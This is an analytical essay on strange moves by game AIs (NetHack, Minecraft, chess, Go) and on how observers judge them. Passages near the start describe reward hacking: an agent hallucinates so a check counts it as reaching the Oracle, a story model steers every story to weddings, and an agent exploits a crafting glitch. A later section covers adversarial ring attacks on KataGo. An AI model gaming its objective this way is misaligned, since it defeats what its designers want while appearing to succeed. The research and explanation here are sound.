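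*Motif* (2023) built a reward from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in *NetHack*, then used it to train an agent that didn't itself use language. With this reward alone, the agent played more like a person than an agent trained on the game's own reward did. It stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels.

One task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of *NetHack*. The agent also received a reward from the game environment when it stood next to the Oracle. Its measured success rate was 40%, which no earlier method had come near. But according to Dharna and colleagues, the agent spent the whole game on the first level looking for a yellow mould, a type of monster. It killed the mould, ate it and began to hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees every monster as some other,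 randomly chosen one, and the choice keeps changing. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the environment counted this as success because it checked only what was on the screen.

Eating a hallucinogenic monster was a skilful way to get the reward here, though it looks like a beginner's mistake. It didn't advance the real aim, since the agent never went near the Oracle. Most or all of the 40% presumably came from hallucinations.

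*Motif* calls this misalignment by composition, because the human-like reward and the task reward caused the problem only in combination. The language model's reward may even have helped the agent find the trick. Earlier agents trained in the same environment did not find it, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply and met rarer parts of the game. That explanation fits the other evidence on lookahead and search, which shows more capable agents finding more good moves and more loopholes, but nobody seems to have tested it separately.

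This case provides little evidence about whether a language model would itself eat the mould, because the model only supplied a reward and the faulty check for the Oracle came from the environment. In a more direct case from OpenAI, Paul Christiano's team trained a language model to continue stories, with a second model scoring how positive the text was. They trained it too hard, and it began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model ended the story and began a new one about a wedding.

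The model had learned from a vast amount of text in which most stories don't end in weddings, but training that rewarded positive text changed what it wrote. Christiano's explanation was that the scoring model judged mood poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. A wedding was therefore the safest way to a high score. Like the boat's time in the lagoon, the weddings served only to raise the score.

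Dharna and colleagues conclude from cases like these that language models and related systems "supercharge" the old failures. That may be true, but their collection can't establish it, because they chose the 26 stories for being surprising, and people don't submit accounts of agents that did the task as intended. Testing the claim would require training both older and newer kinds of agent on the same flawed proxies and counting how often each kind exploits them.

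One of their own stories suggests that human knowledge can also prevent the problem. OpenAI trained an agent to play *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building things, by having it imitate a huge number of online videos. The researchers then rewarded it for obtaining a series of items on the way to harder goals. The agent found a glitch that put an item in its inventory if it clicked on the item in the recipe book and closed the window at the right moment. The item was useless and the agent hadn't spent any materials on it, but the agent still got the reward for it.

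A version of the agent with extra training on the first few minutes of human games didn't do this. People make a crafting table and simple tools at the start of almost every game, so this version had a strong habit of making them properly. The broader version was also trained on people making these items, but alongside everything else that happens in *Minecraft*, and its habit was apparently too weak to outweigh an immediate reward. Training on human play seems to help when it covers the exact step where the proxy is wrong.

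Exploiting the glitch was also a poor choice by the agent's own reward. A fake crafting table can't make a pickaxe, which the agent needs to reach more valuable items. Dharna and colleagues expect that an agent that already knew how to get those items would give up the trick, because it would lose more reward later than it gained immediately. The faulty reward made the fake table attractive, but the agent kept using it because it hadn't yet learned how much reward a real table could lead to.

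## When is an odd move an error, or a matter of indifference?

The *Minecraft* agent was wrong, by its own reward, to keep making fake crafting tables. Programs make mistakes like this even when their objective is exactly what players want, such as winning at chess or Go. They also make moves that look like mistakes but leave them no worse off by their objective. Viewers see a program give up a piece or some territory for no apparent reason in both cases, but the designer would have to fix something different in each.

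### Losses just out of sight

A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead has no information about what happens after that. If it is about to lose something, it may make moves that only delay the loss past that limit, because it cannot distinguish a loss beyond the limit from one it has avoided. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion at correspondence chess, called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973).

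Suppose a program is playing Black in this invented position, and it is Black's turn:

- White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a bishop on d3, and pawns on a2, d4, e3, f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a bishop on d6, a knight on a1, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

White's rook attacks the knight. The knight can move to two squares, and White can take it on either, so Black can't save it.

The program is playing Black and has a knight stuck on a1. It looks one move ahead for each side and counts material. If it makes a quiet move, White takes the knight and Black is three points worse off. If its bishop takes the pawn on h2 with check, White's best reply is to take the bishop with the king. Black has then lost a bishop for a pawn, which is only two points worse, so the program gives up the bishop. But the knight is still stuck, and White takes it a move later, leaving Black five points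 worse off instead of three.

Human attackers sacrifice a bishop on this square, or on h7 when playing White, often enough that the move has a name, the Greek gift. A viewer could easily mistake the program's blunder for the start of an attack.

If the program looked two moves ahead for each side, it would find both losses and keep its bishop. But in a position with more checks, it could delay the loss beyond that limit too, giving up more material with each check. Longer lookahead makes the horizon effect rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Berliner also described an opposite version, in which a program takes a small gain within its lookahead when waiting would have brought a larger one.

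### Estimates that win because they are wrong

A program can also go wrong simply by choosing the move with the highest estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose a program has ten equally good moves, each worth 0. Its estimates have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so it doesn't overrate moves in general. But it plays the move with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 1.54 with ten moves and about 2.5 with a hundred. So the program overrates the move it chooses, and the more moves it compares, the more it overrates that move.

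This does no harm if the moves really are equally good. But if there is also an eleventh move, a familiar one worth 0.5 that the program estimates exactly, at least one of the other ten estimates will be above 0.5 by luck more than 97 times in 100. The program will then choose a move it has overestimated instead of the best one.

A program that considers more moves has more chances to find a surprisingly good one, as we saw earlier, but also more chances to overestimate a bad one. Its estimates are probably least reliable for moves that rarely came up in training, so the bad moves it chooses by mistake will often look odd to people too.

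More search reduces this error. If the program averages 100 independent trials of each move, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, and it overrates the best-looking of the ten moves by only about 0.15. Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. AlphaGo's rule of playing the move it has tried most often also gives some protection, because a high average from a few lucky trials isn't enough for a move to be chosen.

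But averaging removes only errors that differ from one trial to the next. If a network misjudges a whole type of position, the program can run thousands of trials and get the same wrong answer in most of them.

### After move 78

AlphaGo was ahead in its fourth game against Lee Sedol when Lee played move 78, a white stone wedged between black ones. AlphaGo's prior for the move was as low as for its own move 37, so it had probably looked very little beyond it. Hassabis posted on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. At that point its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70%, and the estimate didn't plunge until about move 87.

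Move 79 was an ordinary search error. Between moves 87 and 101, AlphaGo played a string of stranger moves that gave away points for little in return. David Ormerod, who reported on the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought they were typical of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search.

AlphaGo's method of evaluating positions suggests why. It combined the value network's estimate with the results of fast playouts, in which a much simpler program finished the game for both sides. Suppose steady play would give AlphaGo a 30% chance of winning. A crude threat would win the game if Lee ignored it but leave AlphaGo with only a 25% chance if he answered, which he always would. If the simple program, playing Lee's side, misses the answer in one playout in ten, the threat scores 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 100% = 32.5%, and AlphaGo plays it. Such a threat also delays the bad outcome, as the bishop check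 did in the chess example.

It seems less likely that AlphaGo had already lost, so that every move scored about the same and the wasted points didn't matter. DeepMind had AlphaGo resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it played on until move 180. The professional An Younggil also thought the final losing move was 105. If he was right, the game was still open while AlphaGo was throwing points away, and those moves were errors.

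### A weak player that beats KataGo

Lee had to find AlphaGo's weakness during a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such weaknesses in KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during lookahead, but had no access to the network's inner workings.

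The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without lookahead, in 99.9% of their games by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, territory with enemy stones in it doesn't count. KataGo's pass would have been reasonable in a friendly game, because two people would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

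They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. A group survives as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it. Information about liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a ring of stones it may circulate, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and rates a dying group as very safe.

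The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. But a Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough of a lead for a human professional to beat anybody.

These losses are search errors, because KataGo's main objective is to win. More search should therefore reduce them, and it does so slowly. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 trials per move, which is already well above human strength. It won 82% when KataGo used a million trials and 72% when KataGo used ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each and could easily be off by ten points. Still, KataGo lost most of its games even with over 2,000 times as much search. Ten million trials take more than an hour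 per move on a good home computer.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

For one of these defences, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, and some people suspected that this was why KataGo misjudged large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

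New attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The 27% figure in this table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Trials per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
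| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence faced a different attacker, and an attacker's win rate depends partly on how long the researchers trained it. Attacks did become harder, though. Another attacker beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 trials, but in only 4% at 4,096.

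KataGo could learn to resist any particular attacker with fairly little computing. It was much worse at learning the general idea that a ring can die, which a human beginner picks up quickly. Small changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it were enough to make it fail again. More rounds of training might eventually cover the variations, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

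The transformer's defeat makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) supports this on a small scale. It tests AlphaZero's method in Connect Four and another game, both small enough for a computer to look up perfect play. During self-play, a program may win from a position it should have lost, because its copy misses the right reply. The position then goes into the training data as a win. The study covers only those two games, so it shows how self-play could preserve a blind spot in Go but doesn't establish that it did.

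One attacker exploited a different weakness with what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives its opponent two stones, apparently to take one back. But a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. The attacker won 91% of games this way against KataGo running 512 trials per move.

Tseng and colleagues found that the gift didn't benefit KataGo even without the rule, though it would look like a deep sacrifice to a spectator. In an ordinary position, giving two stones and taking one back often makes no difference to the final score, so KataGo may have picked up a harmless habit that the attacker learned to punish. That is only a guess, but it shows how a move that usually doesn't matter can become an error.

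### Points that don't count

A program like AlphaGo, whose objective is to win by any margin, may give points away when it is ahead. This can happen for two reasons.

Suppose a program leads by 12 points, and one move keeps the whole lead and wins 98% of the time, while another gives up nine points to settle a dangerous fight and wins 99% of the time. The program chooses the second because it is safer, as a sensible person might. If both moves win 99% of the time, the program is indifferent between them. It may still give up the nine points, for example because its prior for that move is higher and the search has tried it more often.

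So the winning margin is a poor measure of how close a game was. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this doesn't mean he nearly won.

This indifference makes a Go program less useful to people studying their own games, because its moves stop being instructive once one side is well ahead. It also causes trouble in handicap games, where the stronger player starts far behind. If every move has almost no chance of winning, the program has little basis for choosing among them.

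Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, dealt with both problems by adding a term for the score to KataGo's objective:

utility = (1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final lead in points and b is the width of the board, normally 19. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead it predicts. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

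If we treat the final score as certain, finishing five points better than predicted adds about 0.066 with a weight of 0.4, and finishing five points worse subtracts the same. An extra percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02. Five points on the board are therefore worth about 3.3 percentage points of winning chance, and KataGo will keep them if two moves are equally likely to win. (It actually averages over a range of possible scores, which makes the effect of a few points somewhat smaller.)

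The arctangent flattens out, so each extra point adds less as the gain grows. Forty extra points add about 0.29, only a little over four times as much as five points do. This gives KataGo less reason to gamble on a huge win. Resetting x₀ before each search keeps small gains worthwhile when one side is far ahead. If x₀ stayed at zero, five more points would add less than 0.006 for a program already leading by 60.

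The new term also creates a small gap between KataGo's objective and winning. Suppose one move wins 99% of the time, and another wins 97% of the time but brings five more points. By the same calculation, the first scores 0.98 and the second about 1.006, so KataGo chooses the second despite its slightly higher risk of losing. For someone who only wants to win, that is a mildly bad-weird move. Wu wanted a program that was useful for analysis and handicap games, and for that purpose the trade-off seems reasonable. The gap can't grow very large, because the score term only ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, while a win and a loss differ by 2.

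### A draw where people would play on

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess ending in which AlphaZero, playing Black, pushes a pawn to g4. White takes the pawn, Black's queen recaptures and gives a series of checks, and the game is drawn. One of the grandmasters in the study objected that "practically no one would play it". Other moves, such as putting the queen on d2, also led to a draw with best play and carried no risk for Black. They would have been hard for White to defend against, whereas g4 left Black no winning chances.

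Schut and colleagues explain that AlphaZero assumes an equally strong opponent. If White always finds the right defence, g4 and the queen move both score half a point, which gives no basis for choosing between them, and looking further ahead would only confirm the tie.

They also point out that nothing in AlphaZero's training explicitly encouraged it to go for a win. This part of the explanation is less convincing, because AlphaZero's objective does rank a win above a draw. Suppose a human opponent would make a losing mistake after the queen move in one game out of five and draw the rest. The queen move would then score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average, against 0.5 for g4. A program with the same objective would choose the queen move if it modelled the opponent's mistakes, which AlphaZero did not.

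AlphaZero is also indifferent to how long a win takes, and this does come from its objective. Schut and colleagues note that its training included no penalty for slow wins, so it sometimes chooses a long manoeuvre where a person would simplify and finish the game. A discount factor of 0.99 per move would change this by making a certain win in 10 moves worth about 0.90 and one in 50 moves about 0.61.

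### Giving away a queen in a won ending

Chess endings with only a few pieces are the cleanest test, because they rule out search errors. Programmers have worked backwards from all finished positions to build tables of the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. When several moves win, a program that plays from such a table needs some way to choose among them.

The widely used Syzygy tables count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without one. A program that keeps this count low will never let the rule turn a win into a draw, but it may finish the game in a very odd way.

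Suppose White has a king on a1, a queen on b1 and a rook on a2, and Black has a king on g7 and a pawn on g6. White could keep both pieces and soon force checkmate. But the table ranks queen takes pawn highest, because it is the only move that captures the pawn immediately. Black's king then takes the queen, and White still wins with king and rook, but much more slowly.

This move would embarrass a beginner, but it doesn't change the result. If only the result matters, every winning move is equally good, and the program gave up its queen only to choose between equally good moves. More search couldn't improve the choice, because the table has no errors to correct. A program using older tables that count the moves to checkmate would keep its queen. But those tables ignore the 50-move rule, so in some long endings they would lead the program into a draw.

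### What more search can change

More search can fix an error because a bad move's score falls once the search reaches the refutation. In the first chess example, looking ahead one more move for each side lowers the bishop check from −2 to −5, and the program stops playing it. Tied moves stay tied with more search, and separating them takes a different objective, such as KataGo's score term or a reward for winning quickly. The exception is the g4 case, where assuming a more realistic opponent would be enough.

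To find out whether an odd move was an error or a matter of indifference, a designer can run the program again with much more search. The scores are a better guide than the chosen move, because a program may switch between two tied moves for trivial reasons, which wouldn't mean the first was a mistake.

This test can miss errors, though. KataGo's estimates for its doomed rings can stay above 99% until just before the capture, even with far more search than it needs to beat any human. In such cases, adding knowledge may take less computation than adding search. Wang and colleagues give the example of ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, all of them forced. Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of trials per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by having a separate routine work out each ladder and pass the answer to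 the network. He could do that only because Go players already knew about ladders. Nobody had written such a routine for rings, because nobody knew that the weakness could reliably beat the program until the attacker found it.

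## Can an observer tell a brilliant move from a bad one in advance?

A designer who can rerun a program with more search has a fair chance of finding out why it made an odd move. An opponent or spectator usually has only the move and what they know about the player to go on. If the player is stronger than they are, it isn't obvious how much they should trust their own opinion of the move.

### Predicting the result without the moves

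LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge on trying to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. An editor rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do, because an author who could would be just as clever.

If you could predict every move made by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore gave up on predicting its exact moves, but they still knew that it would choose moves to win and that it was good at winning. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to riding to the airport with a friend through a city you don't know, when you can predict that you will arrive but not which turns your friend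 will take.

A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether somebody could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million moves a second, so a person who managed one a second would need over six years to reproduce one second of its calculation. That person would find Deep Blue's move without needing to understand why it was good. Vinge's Principle is about predicting moves using your own judgement of chess.

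Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you could write down how likely you think each option is, and a second program, RandomBlue, could pick its moves at random with those probabilities. You would expect the same moves from both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a rook move you gave a 1% chance, it has probably found an advantage you missed, because it rated that move above all the ones you thought better. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has picked by chance a move you were right to think poor.

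The same surprising move can be a good or bad sign, depending on how you believe the player chose it. Unpredictability alone doesn't show that a player is strong. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program may search for plans where people find it hard to search and still be less competent than they are.

### When to assume that the mistake is yours

Yudkowsky calls a player who deserves the benefit of the doubt "efficient". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

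Efficiency covers both estimates and choices. An efficient agent may be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you can't know beforehand that its figure will be 10% too high, because it could use your reasoning to correct itself. Share prices are a rough parallel. They can turn out badly wrong, but someone who claims to foresee 10% changes in big American companies' prices over a month is probably mistaken. The agent's plan also does at least as well by its own objective as the best plan you can think of. If it picks plan X when you think plan Y would serve that objective better, then Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than you thought.

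Whether an agent is efficient depends on the observer. Arbital advises an ordinary player to treat a modern chess program as efficient, but doesn't give the same advice to a grandmaster with hours to think. It says that even when a program is far stronger than any human, an apparent mistake may still be a real one.

The Go expert who learned to trap KataGo with rings of stones could predict its mistakes, so KataGo wasn't efficient relative to him, although it would presumably have beaten him easily in an ordinary game. A single predictable mistake is enough to rule out efficiency, even for a player who is much stronger on average over many positions. In the discussion under Arbital's article, a defender of the idea of efficiency concedes that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

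### A rook move in 1997

At the end of the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov had two pawns close to promotion. Deep Blue could have given check by moving a rook to f5. It moved the rook to d1 instead, where it did nothing about the pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them and Deep Blue's team resigned.

The check wouldn't have saved the game. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reprints a 1997 analysis by the grandmaster John Nunn. In the line Nunn seems to have thought best for White, Kasparov gets a new queen nine moves later. This made it possible to credit Deep Blue with seeing so far ahead that it knew the check was hopeless. The statistician Nate Silver, who wrote about the match in *The Signal and the Noise*, called the rook move "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Andy Boyd (2015) reports Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence.

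Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, gives a more mundane explanation in an interview with Stephanie Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. The program was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and at the last second a bug made it play a random one. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu gives much the same account in *Behind Deep Blue*, which a participant quotes in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum thread with the computer-chess programmer Robert Hyatt. According to Hsu, the intended move was the check on f5. The same bug, in how the program handled its time, had already made a smaller version of Deep Blue give away a pawn in a training game. The team had been trying to track it down for over a month and fixed it that night.

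Other accounts are muddled. TIME puts the glitch in the second game and says that the computer chose at random because it had no clear preference. Klint Finley notes in Wired that accounts differ on which game it was, and quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Seirawan can't have meant the rook move at the end of the first game, because Deep Blue was losing by then. Campbell and Hsu are more reliable sources because they worked on the program and Hsu names the move and the fault.

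It's much less certain that the move affected Kasparov. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it, but he calls the rest of his story a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial, and Hyatt thinks the connection is idle speculation.

Still, Hyatt's first reaction suggests how easily an expert could misread the move. He first dismissed the bug explanation as nonsense because he thought nobody would program a chess computer to move at random. According to another participant, he also suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue saw, which would have meant an extremely deep search. He accepted the bug explanation after seeing the passages from Hsu's book.

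Greengard and Campbell both say that the second game did unsettle Kasparov. He had set a trap that he expected any computer to fall into, and Deep Blue avoided it. Hyatt says the key moment was move 37, when Kasparov thought that a queen move to b6 would win a pawn. Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move to e4. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov, who later wrote that the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger".

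Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt posted, shows that the program switched from the queen move to the bishop move for a gain of only a twentieth of a pawn. After searching to depth 10, it rated the queen move at 0.55 of a pawn in its favour. At depth 11, that rating fell to 0.32, and the bishop move came out at 0.37.

Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov resigned, although Nunn gives a line in which he could have drawn. According to Greengard, Kasparov would have tried his luck against a person, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". In effect, Kasparov treated Deep Blue as efficient relative to himself just when it had made a mistake he could have punished.

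### How much an expert's objection is worth

Efficiency is a yes-or-no idea, but most players are only partly efficient. A commenter on Arbital suggested that when Google Maps seems to be sending you somewhere stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. That chance should depend on how often the player makes mistakes and how good the observer is at spotting them.

Here is an invented example. An expert watches a game and flags every move that looks like an error. The expert flags 80% of real errors, but also 4% of sound moves. Over 10,000 moves, the results for a strong player and a weak one are:

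| | Errs on 1% of moves | Errs on 20% of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 80 | 1,600 |
| Sound moves flagged | 396 | 320 |
| Chance that a flagged move is an error | 17% | 83% |

The expert judges moves equally well in both columns. But the strong player makes so many more sound moves than errors that the expert's false alarms, though rare, outnumber the errors they catch by about five to one. When a player errs on just under 5% of moves, about half of the flagged moves are errors.

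Even for the strong player, the expert's objection raises the chance of an error from 1% to 17%, which would justify a second look if there is time. But this calculation uses fixed hit rates for the expert, and they probably get worse when the expert judges a much stronger player, whose good moves look stranger and whose errors are subtler. If the expert flags 40% of errors and 10% of sound moves, the 17% drops to about 4%.

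Two observers can also reasonably disagree about the same move if they know different things. Deep Blue's team knew that a bug had produced a senseless move in the previous few weeks, and Kasparov presumably didn't. When Deep Blue made an inexplicable rook move, the team should have suspected the bug first, while Kasparov had more reason to look for a hidden idea.

The observer should also use the error rate for positions like the present one. KataGo may err rarely overall but often when a ring is forming. If half its moves in such positions were errors, a move flagged by the same expert would have a 95% chance of being a mistake.

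### Do winning plans usually look stupid?

One could go further and expect that a program much better than people will usually win with plans that look stupid. The argument is that people have already tried the plans that look sensible, so any new way to win is probably one they dismissed without trying.

Even if new winning plans tend to look stupid, that doesn't help an observer much. Suppose people have tried all the sensible-looking plans in a game, and 1,000 stupid-looking ones remain, of which five would work. Any new winning plan will then look stupid, but a stupid-looking plan chosen at random has only a 0.5% chance of winning. An observer should take such a plan seriously if there is evidence that the player can pick out the five that work.

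There are also reasons to doubt the premise. Old chess programs often played ugly moves because their judgement was limited, and they won anyway because people couldn't match their calculation. Many players find AlphaZero's games beautiful. Speedruns support the premise better, since the fastest way through a video game can look like nonsense to an ordinary player. But speedrunners usually find these routes by trying things over and over in a game that behaves the same way every time, much as playfun did with its emulator. A plan that has to work the first time, against people who may react in several ways, can't rely as heavily on a coincidence of timing.

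Some good moves may look odd for a different reason. People break a hard problem into smaller goals because they can't calculate all the way to the end. A program that calculates further needs such goals less, so its moves may serve no purpose a person could name, even if they don't look especially stupid.

### Skill at what?

So far "error" has meant a move that hurts the player's chances of winning, and winning is the goal for both chess programs and chess players. A program's good record is a much weaker reason to trust its strange-looking moves when its objective is a proxy for what people want.

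Arbital defines efficiency relative to an agent's own preferences, so an agent can be perfectly efficient at something nobody else wants. In an example from LessWrong, if we found a giant alien machine with sturdy metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that its makers were highly intelligent even if we had no idea what it was for.

A spectator who objected that the boat in *CoastRunners* was going the wrong way round the track might have been told that the program outscored human players, so there was probably a good reason. The reason was that this route earned more points, which had nothing to do with racing. The two columns of the table could describe a single program like this, with errors on 1% of moves when judged by its own score and on 20% when judged by the race. A spectator who cares about the race needs the second column, and somebody has to record races finished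 as well as points scored to know which column applies.

LessWrong's argument about surprises has the same limit. An unexpected move by a competent program is evidence that the program will do better on its objective than observers expected. People who want something else may learn nothing from the move about whether they will get it, or may have reason to expect a worse result.

### Learning to read odd moves

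Observers can get better at telling brilliant moves from bad ones in advance. Schut and colleagues tested whether leading grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human chess lacked. The researchers searched the activity inside AlphaZero's network for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas, including ideas that take several moves to carry out. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another program could learn to use it, then turned the remaining ideas into puzzles.

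In one of these positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces towards the other side. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps its advantage.

Four grandmasters tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and were then tested again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

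The study tested only four grandmasters, and the researchers had selected the ideas partly for being teachable, so we can't infer what share of a program's odd moves people could learn to understand. The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who had picked up one of its bad habits would have scored better too. But the grandmasters didn't accept everything they saw, as the complaint about the drawing pawn move to g4 showed.

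The 2023 paper on Go that Lanctot cited offers similar evidence on a larger scale, though some of the improvement it found in human play could come from memorising good moves rather than understanding them. In both games, people learned after the program had shown them what to do. This should help them judge similar moves, but it helps less with kinds they haven't seen.

### Checking a move before trusting it

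Besides consulting an expert, an observer who has time can play on and see what happens, preferably in a copy of the game where nothing is lost. If the observer judges the outcome by what people want, this can expose a faulty objective as well as a miscalculation. In the coin game, for example, the observer would see the figure lying dead in the pit. But one continuation proves little when luck or an opponent's mistakes affect the result. And playing on after the rook move only confirmed that Deep Blue was losing, which the experts in the audience already knew.

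Rerunning the program or reading its log would have been far more useful there. The intended move was the check, so the log should have shown that the rook move hadn't come from a deep search. But rerunning a program with a deeper search doesn't expose a faulty objective, because the jump into the pit scores 4 however far ahead the program looks.

Another option is to ask a different program. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, used a much later chess program to re-examine Deep Blue's play in the third and fourth games against Kasparov. These are the moves where Nunn's criticism was clearest:

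| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's view | Komodo 8's view |
|---|---|---|
| Game 3, king to h8 | no constructive plan | never a top choice, but the game stays about even |
| Game 4, pawn to a3 | extremely odd, almost no visible purpose | plays the same move |
| Game 4, knight to c3 | "floundering" | plays the same move |
| Game 4, pawn to b4 | very ugly, seriously weakens the king | plays the same move |
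| Game 4, pawn to b5 | inconsistent, weakens the king further | prefers a knight move |

Komodo's analysis supported three of the five moves and rejected one outright, so at least some of Deep Blue's ugly moves weren't simply the errors of a clumsy early program. In 1998, after using the best software he had, Nunn was convinced that Kasparov had missed a win later in the fourth game. Komodo found a defence, and Deep Blue's log shows that Deep Blue had found the same one.

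Albert Silver picked this small sample himself, and it appeared on the website of a company that sells Komodo. Two chess programs may also agree because they share a weakness, so the check is most convincing when the second program works differently from the first. Both programs are also built to win at chess, so their agreement doesn't test whether that goal is the right one, just as a second coin-counting program would also rate the pit as a good move.

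The remaining check is to change the objective slightly and see whether the program still makes the move. In the coin game, the jump scores 4 and the gate 3.5, so a penalty of more than half a coin for dying makes the program choose the gate instead. The designer can tell from this that the jump depends on lives being almost worthless, even without knowing what a life is worth. The gate still beats the safe path by the same margin, because neither involves dying.

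This only works for things that somebody thinks of adding, and it can also flag good moves as suspect. In the earlier example, AlphaZero gave up two points of material to raise its expected result from 0.55 to 0.60. If the designer penalised it by more than 0.025 for each point of material lost, it would keep the bishop. A chess player can dismiss that warning, because pieces matter only for their effect on the result. Whether the same is true of a lost life depends on the game and on why somebody is playing it.

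## Can the foolish moves be removed without losing the brilliant ones?

In the coin game, a designer can stop the program from jumping into the pit by subtracting ten coins from the counter for each death. The program then pays at the gate instead, so this removes the foolish move and keeps the sacrifice. But the designer has to notice that the counter leaves out deaths. Researchers have also tried methods that don't require the designer to spot such omissions, such as keeping a program close to the moves people make, or rewarding only steps that an overseer approves in advance. These methods make it harder for a program to find a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

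### Hints that cancel out

Designers often add rewards to an objective because the original ones come too late for a program to learn from. This is called reward shaping, and it can create a new fault. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. At one point per metre, a circle that takes the bicycle ten metres closer and ten metres back earns ten points, so the agent can keep earning points without reaching the goal.

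The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which describes a kind of extra reward that can't cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the program receives an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

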